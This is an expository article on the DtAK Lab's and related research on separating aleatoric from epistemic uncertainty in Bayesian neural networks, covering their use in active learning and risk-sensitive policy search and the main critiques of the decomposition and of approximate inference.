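# The DtAK Lab's work on uncertainty in Bayesian neural networks for risk-sensitive decisions

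## Two kinds of uncertainty and how a Bayesian neural network separates them

A Bayesian neural network (BNN) has a probability distribution over its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, while an ordinary network has one fixed set of weights. It gives a spread of predictions for each input, and the width of the spread serves as a measure of how uncertain the prediction is. In *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2018) gave two formulas for dividing this measure into a part due to randomness in the world and a part due to a shortage of data. They used the formulas to choose which data to collect and which control policy to run.

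Stefan Depeweg and Steffen Udluft worked at Siemens (Depeweg also at the Technical University of Munich), José Miguel Hernández-Lobato at Cambridge and Finale Doshi-Velez at Harvard. The later papers came from Doshi-Velez's Data to Actionable Knowledge (DtAK) Lab and are mostly about whether the reported uncertainty can be trusted. Weiwei Pan co-wrote many of them.

### Noise and ignorance

Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) illustrate the difference with two questions in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. The first is whether a tossed coin will land heads or tails, and the second is whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means "head" or "tail". Someone who speaks no Swahili should give each answer a 50% probability in both cases, but a dictionary would settle only the second question. Uncertainty about the coin is aleatoric because it comes from randomness in the process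 itself, which more data of the same kind do not remove. Uncertainty about the word is epistemic. It comes from not knowing which model of the world is right, and more data can reduce it.

The distinction between the two kinds of uncertainty matters when a decision-maker has options such as waiting, declining to answer or gathering information. It makes no difference to a single forced bet, and Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that Bayesians often give this as a reason for ignoring it. Suppose the operator of a gas turbine has an uncertain forecast for some setting. If the turbine runs erratically at that setting, more measurements there will not help much, and the operator must either accept the variation or avoid the setting. If nobody has ever run the turbine there, a few test runs may resolve the uncertainty, but until then the forecast could be wrong.

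### From prior to prediction

One starts with a prior, p(W), a distribution over the weights W before any data. Depeweg and colleagues, like most people in the field, give each weight an independent Gaussian centred on zero. Bayes' rule then combines the prior with the data D to give the posterior:

p(W | D) = p(D | W) p(W) / p(D)

Weights that fit the data gain probability and the others lose it. To predict the output y for a new input x, one averages the predictions of all possible networks, each weighted by its posterior probability:

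p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, W) p(W | D) dW

This average is the posterior predictive distribution. Averaging over the prior instead gives the prior predictive distribution, which describes the model's outputs before it is fitted to any data.

The obstacle is p(D), which requires integrating over every possible setting of the weights. The networks in the 2018 toy problems had two hidden layers of 20 units, or about 500 weights, and nobody can compute a 500-dimensional integral of that kind exactly. Three approximations matter for the work described below.

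Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) draws samples from the posterior. It treats the current weights as the position of a particle, gives the particle a random push, and follows it across the landscape defined by the posterior. If HMC runs long enough, it yields samples from the true posterior, so researchers use it as the reference for faster methods. But it is slow, and for a toy problem with 750 data points, Depeweg and colleagues discarded the first 500,000 samples and then kept every tenth of the next 200,000.

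Mean-field variational inference fits an independent Gaussian to each weight. It adjusts the means and variances to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(q‖p), a measure of the gap between the approximation q and the true posterior p. Ordinary gradient descent can do this on large networks, but the approximation ignores every correlation between weights.

The 2018 experiments used a relative of this method, which Hernández-Lobato, Li and colleagues (2015), in *Black-Box α-Divergence Minimization*, had introduced. In the 2018 version q is still a product of independent Gaussians, but the measure of the gap is now the α-divergence:

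D_α(p‖q) = [1 − ∫ p^α q^(1−α) dW] / [α(1 − α)]

As α approaches 0, this becomes the divergence used in variational inference, and q tends to settle on one peak of a posterior that has several. At α = 1, it becomes the same divergence with p and q swapped, and q tends to spread over all the peaks. The algorithm minimises many small divergences, one for each data point, because the global one is too hard to compute. Depeweg and colleagues chose α = 1, which divided the uncertainty in a similar way to HMC; lower values of α did not.

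### A random input

The standard BNN for regression assumes y = f(x; W) + ε, where f is the network, W is its weights, and ε is Gaussian noise with a fixed variance. Once the weights are fixed, the possible outcomes at any x follow a Gaussian distribution with the same variance everywhere. Many authors let the variance change with x, but the distribution at each x is still symmetric with a single peak.

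Noise in real systems is often more complicated. *Learning and Policy Search in Stochastic Dynamical Systems with Bayesian Neural Networks* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2016) uses a test problem in which a canoeist earns more reward the closer he paddles to a waterfall, but goes back to the start if he falls over it. Near the edge, his next position is therefore either a little further along or all the way back, with almost nothing in between. The turbulence is also stronger on one side of the river than on the other, so the noise is heteroscedastic, meaning its size changes with the input.

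Their remedy was the BNN with latent variables (BNN+LV):

y = f(x, z; W) + ε

Here z is an unobserved random number, drawn separately for each data point from a Gaussian with mean zero. Since z passes through the network along with x, the layers can turn this simple Gaussian noise into noise with a much more complicated distribution. Two toy functions from the 2016 paper show how.

- In one, y = 7 sin(x) + 3|cos(x/2)| times a standard Gaussian. The network has only to multiply z by a factor that depends on x, and the noise then has a standard deviation of 3 at x = 0 and vanishes at x = π.
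- In the other, y is 10 sin(x) or 10 cos(x) with equal probability, plus a little noise. The network can return the sine when z is negative and the cosine when z is positive. At x = 0 this puts one peak at 0 and another at 10. The best single Gaussian would centre on 5, where there are hardly any data.

An ordinary neural network can predict the average outcome well but still misjudge how likely different outcomes are. In the canoe problem, its squared error on the canoeist's next position was slightly lower than that of the BNN+LV trained with α = 0.5 (1.289 against 1.347). But its test log-likelihood, the average log-probability that a model gives to held-out data, was far worse (−1.755 against −1.057, where higher is better).

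The latent input z may be pure noise, or it may represent a real factor that nobody recorded. Yacoby, Pan and Doshi-Velez (2019), in *Mitigating the Effects of Non-Identifiability on Inference for Bayesian Neural Networks*, give the example of a patient's response to treatment, where x holds body-mass index and blood pressure and z is the patient's stress level on the day. The added noise ε smooths the predictive distribution. In practice, predictions use a finite number of samples of W and z, so without ε the distribution would be a set of infinitely thin spikes.

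Training yields a posterior for z as well as for W, and it is tempting to use both when predicting. That would be a mistake. Suppose the posterior for one training point says that its z was probably about 2. This is information about that patient on that day. A new patient arrives with a fresh z, independent of the old one, and since the outcome is the thing to be predicted, there is no evidence yet about its value. So for a new input one draws z from its prior and W from its posterior:

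p(y | x, D) = ∫∫ p(y | x, z, W) p(z) p(W | D) dz dW

### Two ways to divide the uncertainty

This last formula mixes the two kinds of uncertainty so that they can't be separated afterward. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate this with coins. A coin known to be fair gives heads with probability 1/2, and so does a coin whose bias is completely unknown, after averaging over the possible biases. Telling the two cases apart requires looking at the individual models before averaging, which both 2018 formulas do by holding W fixed. With W fixed, all remaining randomness comes from z and ε and is aleatoric. Uncertainty that appears only when W varies is epistemic.

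The first formula measures uncertainty by entropy, H, which is high when probability is thinly spread and low when it is concentrated. The total is H[y | x], the entropy of the full predictive distribution. For one fixed W the entropy is H[y | W, x], and its average over the posterior is the aleatoric part. The epistemic part is the difference:

H[y | x] − E_W[ H[y | W, x] ] = I(y; W)

The right-hand side is the mutual information between the output y and the weights W, defined as the average amount by which knowing W would reduce the uncertainty about y. It is never negative, and it is symmetric, so it also equals the average amount by which seeing y would reduce the uncertainty about W. In *Uncertainty Decomposition in Bayesian Neural Networks with Latent Variables*, Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017) started from this reduction in uncertainty about W and derived the formula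 as a rule for choosing the next data point.

The formula predates the 2018 paper. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) credits Depeweg and colleagues with formalising it, while *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith and colleagues, 2024) traces it through earlier work on active learning to the design of experiments in the 1950s. The 2018 paper's new contribution was to use the formula with a network that can represent complicated noise. The entropies of such a network have no closed form, so Depeweg and colleagues estimated them from 500 samples of the weights and 500 of z, using the distances between neighbouring samples of y. They warned that such estimates become difficult when the output has many dimensions.

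The second formula uses variance. Write m(W) for the mean of y given W, and s²(W) for its variance given W. For fixed weights the average of y² is s²(W) + m(W)². Averaging that over the posterior and subtracting the square of the overall mean gives the law of total variance:

Var[y | x] = Var_W[ m(W) ] + E_W[ s²(W) ]

The first term, the variation between networks, is epistemic. The second, the average noise within a network, is aleatoric. Which formula to use depends on the decision. Bickford Smith and colleagues explain that variance is the natural measure for someone who must give a single number and is penalized by the squared error, and entropy for someone who must give a whole distribution and is scored on its log-probability.

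### A worked example

Suppose the posterior consists of three equally likely networks. For some input they predict means of 2, 4 and 6, with noise variances of 1, 1 and 4. The overall mean is 4.

- Epistemic variance: [(2 − 4)² + (4 − 4)² + (6 − 4)²] / 3 = 8/3, or about 2.67.
- Aleatoric variance: (1 + 1 + 4) / 3 = 2.
- Total: 14/3, or about 4.67.

More than half of the uncertainty is therefore the kind that more data might remove. If each network's noise is Gaussian, the entropy formula gives a total uncertainty of about 2.15 nats (the unit of entropy when using natural logarithms), of which 1.65 are aleatoric and 0.50 are epistemic.

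If new data brings the means closer together, to 3.8, 4 and 4.2, without changing the noise variances, the epistemic variance drops to about 0.03. The aleatoric variance is still 2, so the total is now about 2.03.

If the means meet exactly at 4, the epistemic variance is zero because the variance formula compares only the means. The networks still disagree about the noise, since two predict a variance of 1 and the third predicts 4. The entropy formula includes this disagreement and gives a mutual information of about 0.09 nats. *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) shows that two networks can also have the same mean but different peaks, a difference that only the entropy formula detects. Both formulas measure disagreement between networks rather than ignorance itself. Wimmer and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty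 in Machine Learning*, argue that mutual information is a measure of divergence. If all three networks made the same bad prediction, the epistemic term would be zero under either formula.

The aleatoric term can change too. Suppose still more data show that the true noise variance is 1. The third network then drops out or changes, and the aleatoric variance falls from 2 to 1, even though the outcomes are as random as before. Bickford Smith and colleagues make the general objection that, with finite data, the "aleatoric" term only estimates the uncertainty that would remain with unlimited data, and the estimate can be bad. The boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty also depends on which variables are measured. If a clinic starts to record stress levels, part of what z represented as noise becomes an ordinary input whose effect the network must learn.

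Epistemic uncertainty is reducible only by the right data. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case with two regions and a hidden bit, 0 or 1 with equal probability. In region A every label is a fair coin flip, unrelated to the bit. In region B the label is the bit. All the training data come from A, and the task is to predict a label in B. The mutual information is log 2, the largest possible value for a two-way outcome, and the aleatoric term is zero. Even a million more observations from A would not reduce the uncertainty, but one observation from B would remove it. This matters for the industrial problems of the 2018 paper, where the records come from a controller that keeps the system within a narrow range, and more of the same records may provide very little information about what happens outside it.

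## Using the two uncertainties to choose data and policies

### Which input to label next

Active learning means choosing which data to collect when each observation uses limited resources, such as an hour of test time on a turbine. The learner picks a few inputs from a list of candidates, observes their outputs, retrains and repeats. Picking the inputs with the most uncertain predictions favours the noisiest ones, where another observation may provide very little information.

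David MacKay proposed a better rule in 1992: pick the input whose output should narrow the posterior over the weights the most. If entropy measures the width of the posterior, the expected gain from observing y at input x is

H[W | D] − E_y[ H[W | D, x, y] ] = I(W; y)

Nobody can compute the left-hand side directly for a neural network of any size. One would have to retrain it for every candidate input and every output that input might give, and then measure the entropy of a distribution over hundreds of weights. But mutual information is symmetric, so the gain equals the epistemic term of the entropy formula:

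H[y | x] − E_W[ H[y | W, x] ]

This second form contains only entropies of y, which can be estimated from the current posterior. The most informative next input in MacKay's sense is therefore the one with the highest epistemic uncertainty. Houlsby and colleagues based their 2011 method, BALD (Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement), on this form. An input scores highly when each network's prediction is fairly certain but the predictions differ between networks.

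Houlsby and colleagues applied BALD to Gaussian processes, which put a probability distribution directly on functions and usually assume simple Gaussian noise. Depeweg and colleagues applied it to the BNN+LV. They estimated entropy from the distance between each sample of y and its 25th nearest neighbour, since short distances mean that the probability is concentrated. They computed this estimate once for samples pooled from all the networks, which gives the total uncertainty, and once for each network separately. Subtracting the average of the separate estimates from the total leaves the epistemic part.

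### Three toy problems

They tested the rule on the two toy functions described above and on the canoe problem, known as "wet-chicken". The toy functions started with 750 data points and the canoe problem with 7,500. In each of 150 rounds, the learner received 50 random candidate inputs, chose five and retrained from scratch, adding 750 points in all. One version ranked the candidates by epistemic uncertainty. The two baselines were a version that ranked them by total entropy and a Gaussian process that did the same. The table gives the final test log-likelihoods over five repeats.

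| Problem | BNN+LV, epistemic part | BNN+LV, total entropy | Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heteroscedastic | −1.79 ± 0.03 | −1.92 ± 0.03 | −2.09 ± 0.02 |
| Bimodal | −2.04 ± 0.01 | −2.06 ± 0.02 | −2.86 ± 0.01 |
| Wet-chicken | 1.18 ± 0.16 | 0.57 ± 0.20 | −3.22 ± 0.03 |

Comparing the first two columns is a fair test of separating the two uncertainties, because only the selection rule differs between them. The Gaussian process is a different model, and it probably does worse on the bimodal and wet-chicken problems mostly because it cannot represent the noise. On wet-chicken, the epistemic rule gained 0.61 nats, so the final model gave a typical held-out transition about 1.8 times the probability density.

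The two rules nearly tied on the bimodal problem because the data thin out towards the right and both epistemic and total uncertainty rise in that direction, so the rules select much the same points. In the heteroscedastic problem, the data are dense at both edges and in the centre, with gaps between. Epistemic uncertainty peaked in the gaps, but total uncertainty did not identify them.

In the wet-chicken problem, epistemic uncertainty depended on more than the amount of nearby data. Data were scarcest in one corner of the river, away from the waterfall's strongest effects, but epistemic uncertainty was highest in another corner, at the edge of the waterfall. A canoeist there may suddenly return to the start, and learning this jump takes more data than learning that he stops at the upstream end of the river.

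These problems are small. Each toy function has one input, and wet-chicken has four (two for position and two for paddling). The experiment also had no baseline that chose points at random, so it doesn't show how much either rule improves on random choice.

### Penalising two kinds of risk

The second use was in reinforcement learning, which seeks a policy with a low total cost over time. A policy is a rule that turns the current state of a system into an action. Depeweg and colleagues considered the batch version, in which the learner has a fixed set of records from an existing controller and cannot experiment. The learner fits a BNN+LV to the records, simulates the system with it, and adjusts the policy by gradient descent until the simulated cost is low.

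The danger is that the policy exploits errors in the model. A common precaution is to add a penalty for the variability of the simulated cost. Depeweg and colleagues split this penalty in two. If c_t is the cost at step t and C is the sum over all T steps, the policy minimises

J = E[C] + Σ_t √( β² Var_W(E[c_t | W]) + γ² E_W[Var(c_t | W)] )

The weight β sets the aversion to epistemic risk, and γ sets the aversion to aleatoric risk. When β = γ, the expression reduces to the ordinary penalty on the standard deviation, applied at each step. The penalty is per step because low risk at every step implies low risk in the total, but the total can have low risk even when individual steps have large swings that cancel out.

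To estimate J, one draws M networks from the posterior and simulates N runs with each. The costs at each time step form a table with one row per network. The variance of the M row averages estimates the epistemic part, and the average variance within rows estimates the aleatoric part. On the industrial benchmark, M was 50, N was 25 and each run lasted 100 steps. The epistemic estimate is slightly too high because an average of 25 noisy runs still contains one twenty-fifth of the noise variance.

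A one-step example shows what the weights do. Policy A has a slightly lower average cost than policy B, but the networks' estimates of that cost differ. Policy B's average cost is well understood, but its outcomes are noisy.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 10 | 10.5 |
| Epistemic variance | 9 | 1 |
| Aleatoric variance | 1 | 9 |
| J with β = γ = 1 | 13.16 | 13.66 |
| J with β = 1, γ = 0 | 13 | 11.5 |
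| J with β = 0, γ = 1 | 11 | 13.5 |

Policies A and B both have a total variance of 10, so the ordinary penalty is the same for each, and A ranks higher because its expected cost is lower. B ranks higher when the penalty applies only to epistemic risk.

The preference for B is hard to justify for someone who will run the policy only once, since the source of the uncertainty makes no difference to a single forced bet. It makes more sense for an operator who will run the policy many times, because noise then largely averages out, but an error in the model's forecast of the mean recurs in every run.

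### When epistemic risk equals model bias

Depeweg and colleagues gave a more formal reason for penalising epistemic risk, which is that it estimates model bias. They defined the bias of a policy as the squared gap between its expected cost in the real system and under the model, summed over the steps:

b = Σ_t ( E_true[c_t] − E[c_t] )²

The real system is unknown, so they assumed that it is itself a network with latent inputs and some true weights W_true. They then assumed that W_true is a random draw from the approximate posterior q(W). The model's forecast E[c_t] is the average of E[c_t | W] over that same distribution, and the average squared distance from an average is a variance. Therefore

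E[b] = Σ_t Var_W( E[c_t | W] )

which is the sum of the epistemic variances in J before weighting. (J itself penalises their square roots.)

The result depends entirely on the second assumption. Suppose the networks in q predict mean costs scattered around 10 with a variance of 1, while the true mean is 15. The formula gives an expected bias of 1, but the actual bias is 25. If q is too narrow or centered in the wrong place, the penalty will be small even where the bias is large.

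### Two industrial simulators

The first test used the industrial benchmark, a public simulator with properties typical of industrial plants. A controller adjusts three settings called velocity, gain and shift. The existing controller steered velocity and gain towards values between 40 and 60 on a scale of 0 to 100, so the 30,000 recorded transitions left large parts of the state space unexplored.

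A policy trained without a risk penalty had high model bias and a high cost when run in the simulator. In one set of runs, its actual cost began to diverge from the forecast after about 20 steps. With β = 4 and γ = 0, the actual cost was lower and stayed close to the forecast. With β = 0 and γ = 4, the bias was slightly higher, but the costs varied less. Over the whole range of weights, the trade-off between cost and bias was best with no penalty on noise (γ = 0). Raising β reduced the bias further but increased the average cost.

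The other test used a modified version of HAWC2, a standard wind turbine simulator, with about 5,000 transitions recorded close to the neutral action. The best trade-offs came at γ = 7.5. Depeweg and colleagues explain that turbulence strongly affects the average cost in the noisy regions, so policies do better by avoiding them.

The baselines were the policy without a penalty, the ordinary penalty with β = γ, and a network without uncertainty that had a penalty for moving away from the recorded states. The last method is much simpler than the BNN+LV and showed a similar pattern on the industrial benchmark, but with a worse trade-off.

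These results support separate weights, since the best γ was zero in one problem and large in the other. But both systems are simulations, and the paper gives the results only as curves, so the size of the gain is hard to state. Depeweg and colleagues could identify the best weights by running every policy in the true simulator, but the operator of a real plant would have to choose β and γ using only the records.

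### Are entropy and variance the right measures?

Wimmer and colleagues made the most direct criticism of the entropy formula. They listed properties that a measure of uncertainty should have and showed that mutual information lacks several. Their examples are about classification, and the simplest involve a coin. If every possible bias of the coin is equally likely, which is the usual way to represent complete ignorance, the formula assigns 0.72 bits to aleatoric uncertainty and only 0.28 to epistemic. Epistemic uncertainty reaches its maximum of 1 bit when the coin is known to have either two heads or two tails, even though someone who knows this surely knows more than someone who knows nothing about the coin's bias.

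This is a serious problem if mutual information is supposed to measure ignorance, but much less of one for active learning. A single toss of the two-headed or two-tailed coin shows which it is, while a single toss of the unknown coin reveals little about its bias. A rule for choosing the next observation should therefore pick the first coin, and a rule based on mutual information does. Wimmer and colleagues note that Houlsby and colleagues introduced the measure for a slightly different purpose, to reduce uncertainty about the model.

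They also object to adding the two parts together. They argue that total and epistemic uncertainty should both be at their maximum before any data arrive. If both are measured on the same scale, the aleatoric part must then be zero, even when the process is noisy. This argument doesn't apply directly to the 2018 regression problems, because neither variance nor the entropy of a continuous quantity has a maximum. But the underlying concern still applies, because the aleatoric term is only an estimate and depends on what the learner doesn't know. In their image experiments, the aleatoric estimate fell as the training set grew in three cases out of four, although the noise in the data didn't change.

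In *An Axiomatic Assessment of Entropy- and Variance-based Uncertainty Quantification in Regression*, Bülte, Sale and colleagues (2025) adapted the list of properties to regression and found faults in both 2018 formulas. The entropy of a continuous quantity can be negative, which makes no sense as an amount of aleatoric uncertainty. For Gaussian noise, this happens whenever the standard deviation is below about 0.24 in the chosen units. The epistemic term, the mutual information, is a difference of two entropies and can't be negative, so this objection doesn't apply to the active-learning rule. But the term can change when it arguably should not. In one example, the networks disagreed only about the noise variance, and moving the whole range of variances upward without widening it cut the mutual information from 0.0226 to 0.0010.

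The variance formula did better on their list. Its main fault, shown in the worked example above, is that it misses disagreement about the noise, and this affects the risk criterion. If half the networks predict a cost variance of 1 and the other half 19, with the same mean, the epistemic risk is zero and the aleatoric risk is 10. A user who sets γ = 0 will ignore a disagreement that more data could resolve.

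Bickford Smith and colleagues answer this line of criticism by arguing that the user's loss function determines the choice of measure. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) extends the idea by including in the risk a bias term for the mismatch between the model and the world. Others have looked for better general measures. *On the QUEST for Uncertainty Quantification via Highest Density Regions* (2026) constructs measures for regression that satisfy a similar list of axioms, though one axiom holds only in a weak form. *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression* (Bülte, Sale and colleagues, 2026) offers a family of measures that lets the user choose, for example, how much weight to give extreme outcomes.

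### Are the two estimates separate in practice?

Even when a formula for splitting uncertainty is sound, its two parts can carry the same information in practice. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) tested this in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* by applying the entropy formula to twelve methods that produce a distribution over predictions, using ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The rank correlation between the two parts was between 0.78 and 0.99, so images with high "aleatoric" uncertainty usually had high "epistemic" uncertainty too.

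Some correlation is unavoidable, because ambiguous images are also rarer in the training data, but they estimated that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. They also found a correlation of only 0.15 between an ordinary network's uncertainty and a measure of how far an image lies from the training data in the network's internal representation. The distance measure had an advantage in their test of epistemic uncertainty, because they had tuned it on the same kind of corrupted images that it then had to detect. The advantage disappeared when the corruption was one level more severe.

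High correlation between the two parts hurts active learning because the method uses only the ranking. If both parts rank the candidates in the same order, so does their sum, and splitting the total gains nothing. The bimodal toy problem was a mild case of this. In the other two 2018 problems the parts had clearly different shapes, and HMC gave similar results for the heteroscedastic function, so the separation was real there. Depeweg and colleagues did not report the correlation for the industrial simulators. Mucsányi and colleagues tested only classification, on two image datasets with fully trained models, and left regression to future work. Their result is a warning about large networks in general, but it does not show that the variance formula fails on a turbine.

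A good test is also hard to define. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) show in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* that the best possible strategies for the two usual tests, active learning and detecting unfamiliar inputs, do not match the standard epistemic scores. A score may therefore do poorly on either test because it does not suit the task.

### Reducible by how much, and when?

Bickford Smith and colleagues think that the words "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are used for too many things: the model's uncertainty, the part of that uncertainty that more data will remove, the accuracy of the predictions and the spread of the data. They would start from a decision and its loss, then ask how much the expected loss would fall after collecting particular data in a particular way.

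They tested mutual information on simple models that allow exact Bayesian inference, with between 1 and 1,000 observations. It was often a poor estimate of the long-run fall in predictive entropy, but a better estimate of how much information the next observation would give about the model's parameters. The errors arose because a model trained on few observations is bad at simulating the data that will come next.

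This helps explain the 2018 results. Active learning looks only one step ahead, so the short-run quantity matters more. Bickford Smith and colleagues found that mutual information beat total entropy as a selection rule even where total entropy better estimated the long-run reduction. They add that choosing data for their effect on the predictions of interest can work better still, because some of what a model learns about its weights doesn't affect those predictions.

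The criticism by Bickford Smith and colleagues is a more serious problem for the risk criterion. It applies equally to variance and entropy, and to regression and classification. In the batch setting, nobody will collect more data before the policy runs, so it hardly matters whether the uncertainty is reducible. The operator needs to know how wrong the forecast is. Bickford Smith and colleagues insist that a model's own uncertainty is not a reliable guide to this without some outside check. The link between epistemic risk and model bias has no such check and instead assumes that the truth is a draw from q.

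### Correcting the two parts separately

One remedy is to accept that both estimates may be wrong and use held-out data to rescale them. The usual correction, temperature scaling, makes all predictions more or less confident by a single factor. It can't help a model that overstates the noise and understates its own ignorance. Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026), in *JUCAL*, use two factors for an ensemble, a set of separately trained networks whose disagreement represents epistemic uncertainty. If f_m is the vector of raw class scores from network m and f̄ is the average over the networks, the corrected scores are

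[ f̄ + c₂ (f_m − f̄) ] / c₁

Raising c₁ makes every network less confident, which mainly increases the aleatoric part. Raising c₂ moves the networks' predictions further apart, which increases the epistemic part, mostly at inputs where the predictions already differ. JUCAL uses the values of c₁ and c₂ that together give the highest log-likelihood on the held-out data.

On text classification, this correction improved the log-likelihood loss by up to 15% over existing calibration methods, and a corrected ensemble of five networks could outperform a temperature-scaled ensemble of 50. The two uncertainty estimates also behaved more as expected. With ten times as much training data, the epistemic estimate of the larger ensembles fell on all six datasets, while the aleatoric estimate showed no consistent trend.

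JUCAL's two constants resemble β and γ, but they correct errors in the model, whereas β and γ express how much the user dislikes each kind of risk. A user of the 2018 criterion would ideally use both pairs. CLEAR, a 2025 method by Azizi and colleagues, had already applied the two-constant idea to regression. Rescaling cannot help when all the networks give the same wrong answer, because f_m − f̄ is then zero and stays zero whatever the value of c₂. In the industrial problems, the held-out records would also come from the same cautious controller as the training records, so they could confirm the model's uncertainty only within the narrow range where the plant had already run.

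## Whether approximate inference reports the right uncertainty

Active learning and the risk penalty both rely on the approximate posterior, q, being close to the true one. Researchers usually judge q by how well it predicts held-out data. *Quality of Uncertainty Quantification for Bayesian Neural Network Inference* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2019) showed that this test can favour the wrong method.

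### Why a poor approximation can score well

The lab compared ten inference methods on problems small enough for HMC to serve as the reference. In the regression tasks, each network had one hidden layer of 50 units, and every method used the same prior and the true noise level.

In the first task, y = 0.1x³ plus noise. The training inputs lay between −4 and −1 and between 1 and 4, while the test inputs also covered the gap between them. The prior allows many curves through the gap, so HMC's predictions spread out there. Probabilistic Backpropagation, a fast approximate method, predicted the same average curve with much less uncertainty. Its 95% intervals averaged 2.01 wide, compared with 3.09 for HMC. Yet its test log-likelihood was better, at −0.25 compared with −0.42.

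This happened because the true curve is nearly flat in the gap and stays close to the average prediction. When a forecast is centred on the right value, a narrower one scores higher: the log-density at the centre of a Gaussian is −0.23 if its standard deviation is 0.5, but −0.70 if it is 0.8. HMC scored lower because the prior allowed for more variation than this function has, which is a fault of the model. Probabilistic Backpropagation's inference error narrowed its forecast, partly offsetting that fault. If the curve had a large bump in the gap, the narrow forecast could have scored far worse. Coverage, the share of true outcomes that fall inside a model's stated interval, was 100% for every method, so it could not separate them either.

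Yao and colleagues therefore built a second task in which the function varies about as much as functions drawn from the prior typically do, so that a good score is better evidence of good inference. The task had 80 training inputs in the outer parts of the range and only two in the middle third.

| Method | Test log-likelihood | Coverage of 95% interval | Mean interval width |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | −1.40 | 0.86 | 1.79 |
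| Stochastic-gradient HMC | −1.27 | 0.86 | 2.62 |
| Ensemble | −6.65 | 0.84 | 1.50 |
| Black-box α | −5.41 | 0.78 | 6.57 |
| Bayes by Backprop | −41.12 | 0.46 | 1.67 |
| Probabilistic Backpropagation | −106.78 | 0.32 | 0.81 |

Probabilistic Backpropagation had the best log-likelihood on the first task and the worst on this one. Bayes by Backprop, a standard form of mean-field variational inference, covered fewer than half of the outcomes. Stochastic-gradient HMC, which computes each step from a small batch of data, came closest to HMC, the reference. But its log-likelihood was slightly better than HMC's even though its intervals were almost 50% wider, so even on this task log-likelihood does not rank methods by their closeness to the true posterior. The ensemble nearly matched HMC's coverage but had a much worse log-likelihood, a measure that heavily penalises outcomes far outside the interval.

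More flexible approximations did not reliably help. Three of the methods represent dependence between weights, and their coverage was only 0.63 to 0.65. On the first task, Yao and colleagues also fitted a single Gaussian with all the pairwise correlations to the HMC samples. Its predictions still differed greatly from HMC's, which suggests that the weights depend on each other in ways that correlations don't capture.

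The 2018 paper used a method from the black-box α family, with α = 1. Yao and colleagues tried four values of α between 0.3 and 1 but reported results only for 0.3, which they had selected by log-likelihood, so their figures don't show how close α = 1 comes to HMC. They also warn that active learning, when used to test uncertainty, has the same weakness, because its results depend on the quality of both the model and the inference. The 2018 gains in active learning are evidence that the selection rule was useful, but not that q was close to the true posterior.

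### Too narrow in some directions, too wide in others

Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026) proved in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* that, at least in Bayesian linear regression, mean-field inference can overestimate predictive variance as well as underestimate it, even though it has a reputation for making q too narrow.

In the model y = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + noise, if x₁ and x₂ are equal in every training example, the data determine the sum of the two weights but provide no information about their difference. If the inverse of the posterior covariance matrix has 11 on the diagonal and 10 elsewhere, the mean-field approximation ignores the 10s and gives each weight a variance of 1/11.

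| Input | Exact variance of the prediction | Mean-field variance |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), like the training data | 0.095 | 0.18 |
| (1, −1), unlike the training data | 2.00 | 0.18 |

The mean-field approximation nearly doubles the variance where there are data and understates it by a factor of 11 where there are none. Odgers and colleagues show that whenever all weights have the same prior variance, the mean-field variance averaged over the training inputs is at least as large as the exact variance.

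This pattern is bad for learning a policy from a fixed set of records because the epistemic penalty would be too high near the recorded states and too low in the unexplored states where the model is most likely to be wrong. On Yao and colleagues' second task, which used neural networks rather than linear regression, most methods also understated the uncertainty where data were sparse.

### Latent inputs that absorb the signal

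The BNN+LV has a further problem, non-identifiability, which means that different parameter values explain the observed data equally well. Yacoby and colleagues start with a network that has a single unit. For positive values of x + z its output is

f(x, z; W) = W(x + z)

Suppose the true weight W is 2, and a data point has x = 1 and z = 0.5. The output is 2 × (1 + 0.5) = 3. A weight of 4 with z = −0.25 gives the same output, since 4 × (1 − 0.25) = 3. More generally, replacing W by W/C and each z by (C − 1)x + Cz leaves the output at every training point unchanged, for any non-zero C. But for a new input the model draws a fresh z, centred on zero. At x = 2, the network with weight 2 predicts about 4, while the network with weight 4 predicts about 8, with twice the spread due to z.

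Ordinary BNNs are non-identifiable too, since one can swap two hidden units, but this is harmless because the swapped network makes the same predictions for every input.

The prior can favour the wrong solution over the true values, because the prior on z favours small values and the replacement can make the z's smaller. If z has variance 1 and the average of x² is 2, then with C = 0.5 the average squared latent input falls from 1 to 0.5² × 2 + 0.5² × 1 = 0.75. This adds an average of 0.125 per data point to the log posterior of the wrong solution, or 125 for 1,000 points. The prior on W contributes only once, so its influence becomes negligible as the data grow.

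The theorem makes this precise. It assumes that

- the prior density on W is bounded;
- the inputs are independent draws from a distribution with finite mean and variance;
- the latent inputs are independent Gaussian draws with mean zero;
- the average of x² exceeds the variance of z.

Then for every C between some threshold (1/3 in the example) and 1, the probability that the rescaled parameters have a higher posterior density than the true ones approaches 1 as the number of data points grows. A second theorem gives a similar result for a network with one hidden layer, without requiring the last condition.

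Both theorems concern the mode, the most probable combination of the weights and all the latent inputs. Predictions use the posterior for the weights alone, after averaging over the latent inputs, and this averaging may remove the bias. In the one-unit case, a weight of 4 implies outputs around 4x for large positive inputs, so data around 2x would rule that weight out. Yacoby and colleagues leave open whether the posterior predictive distribution of a BNN+LV converges to the truth in general.

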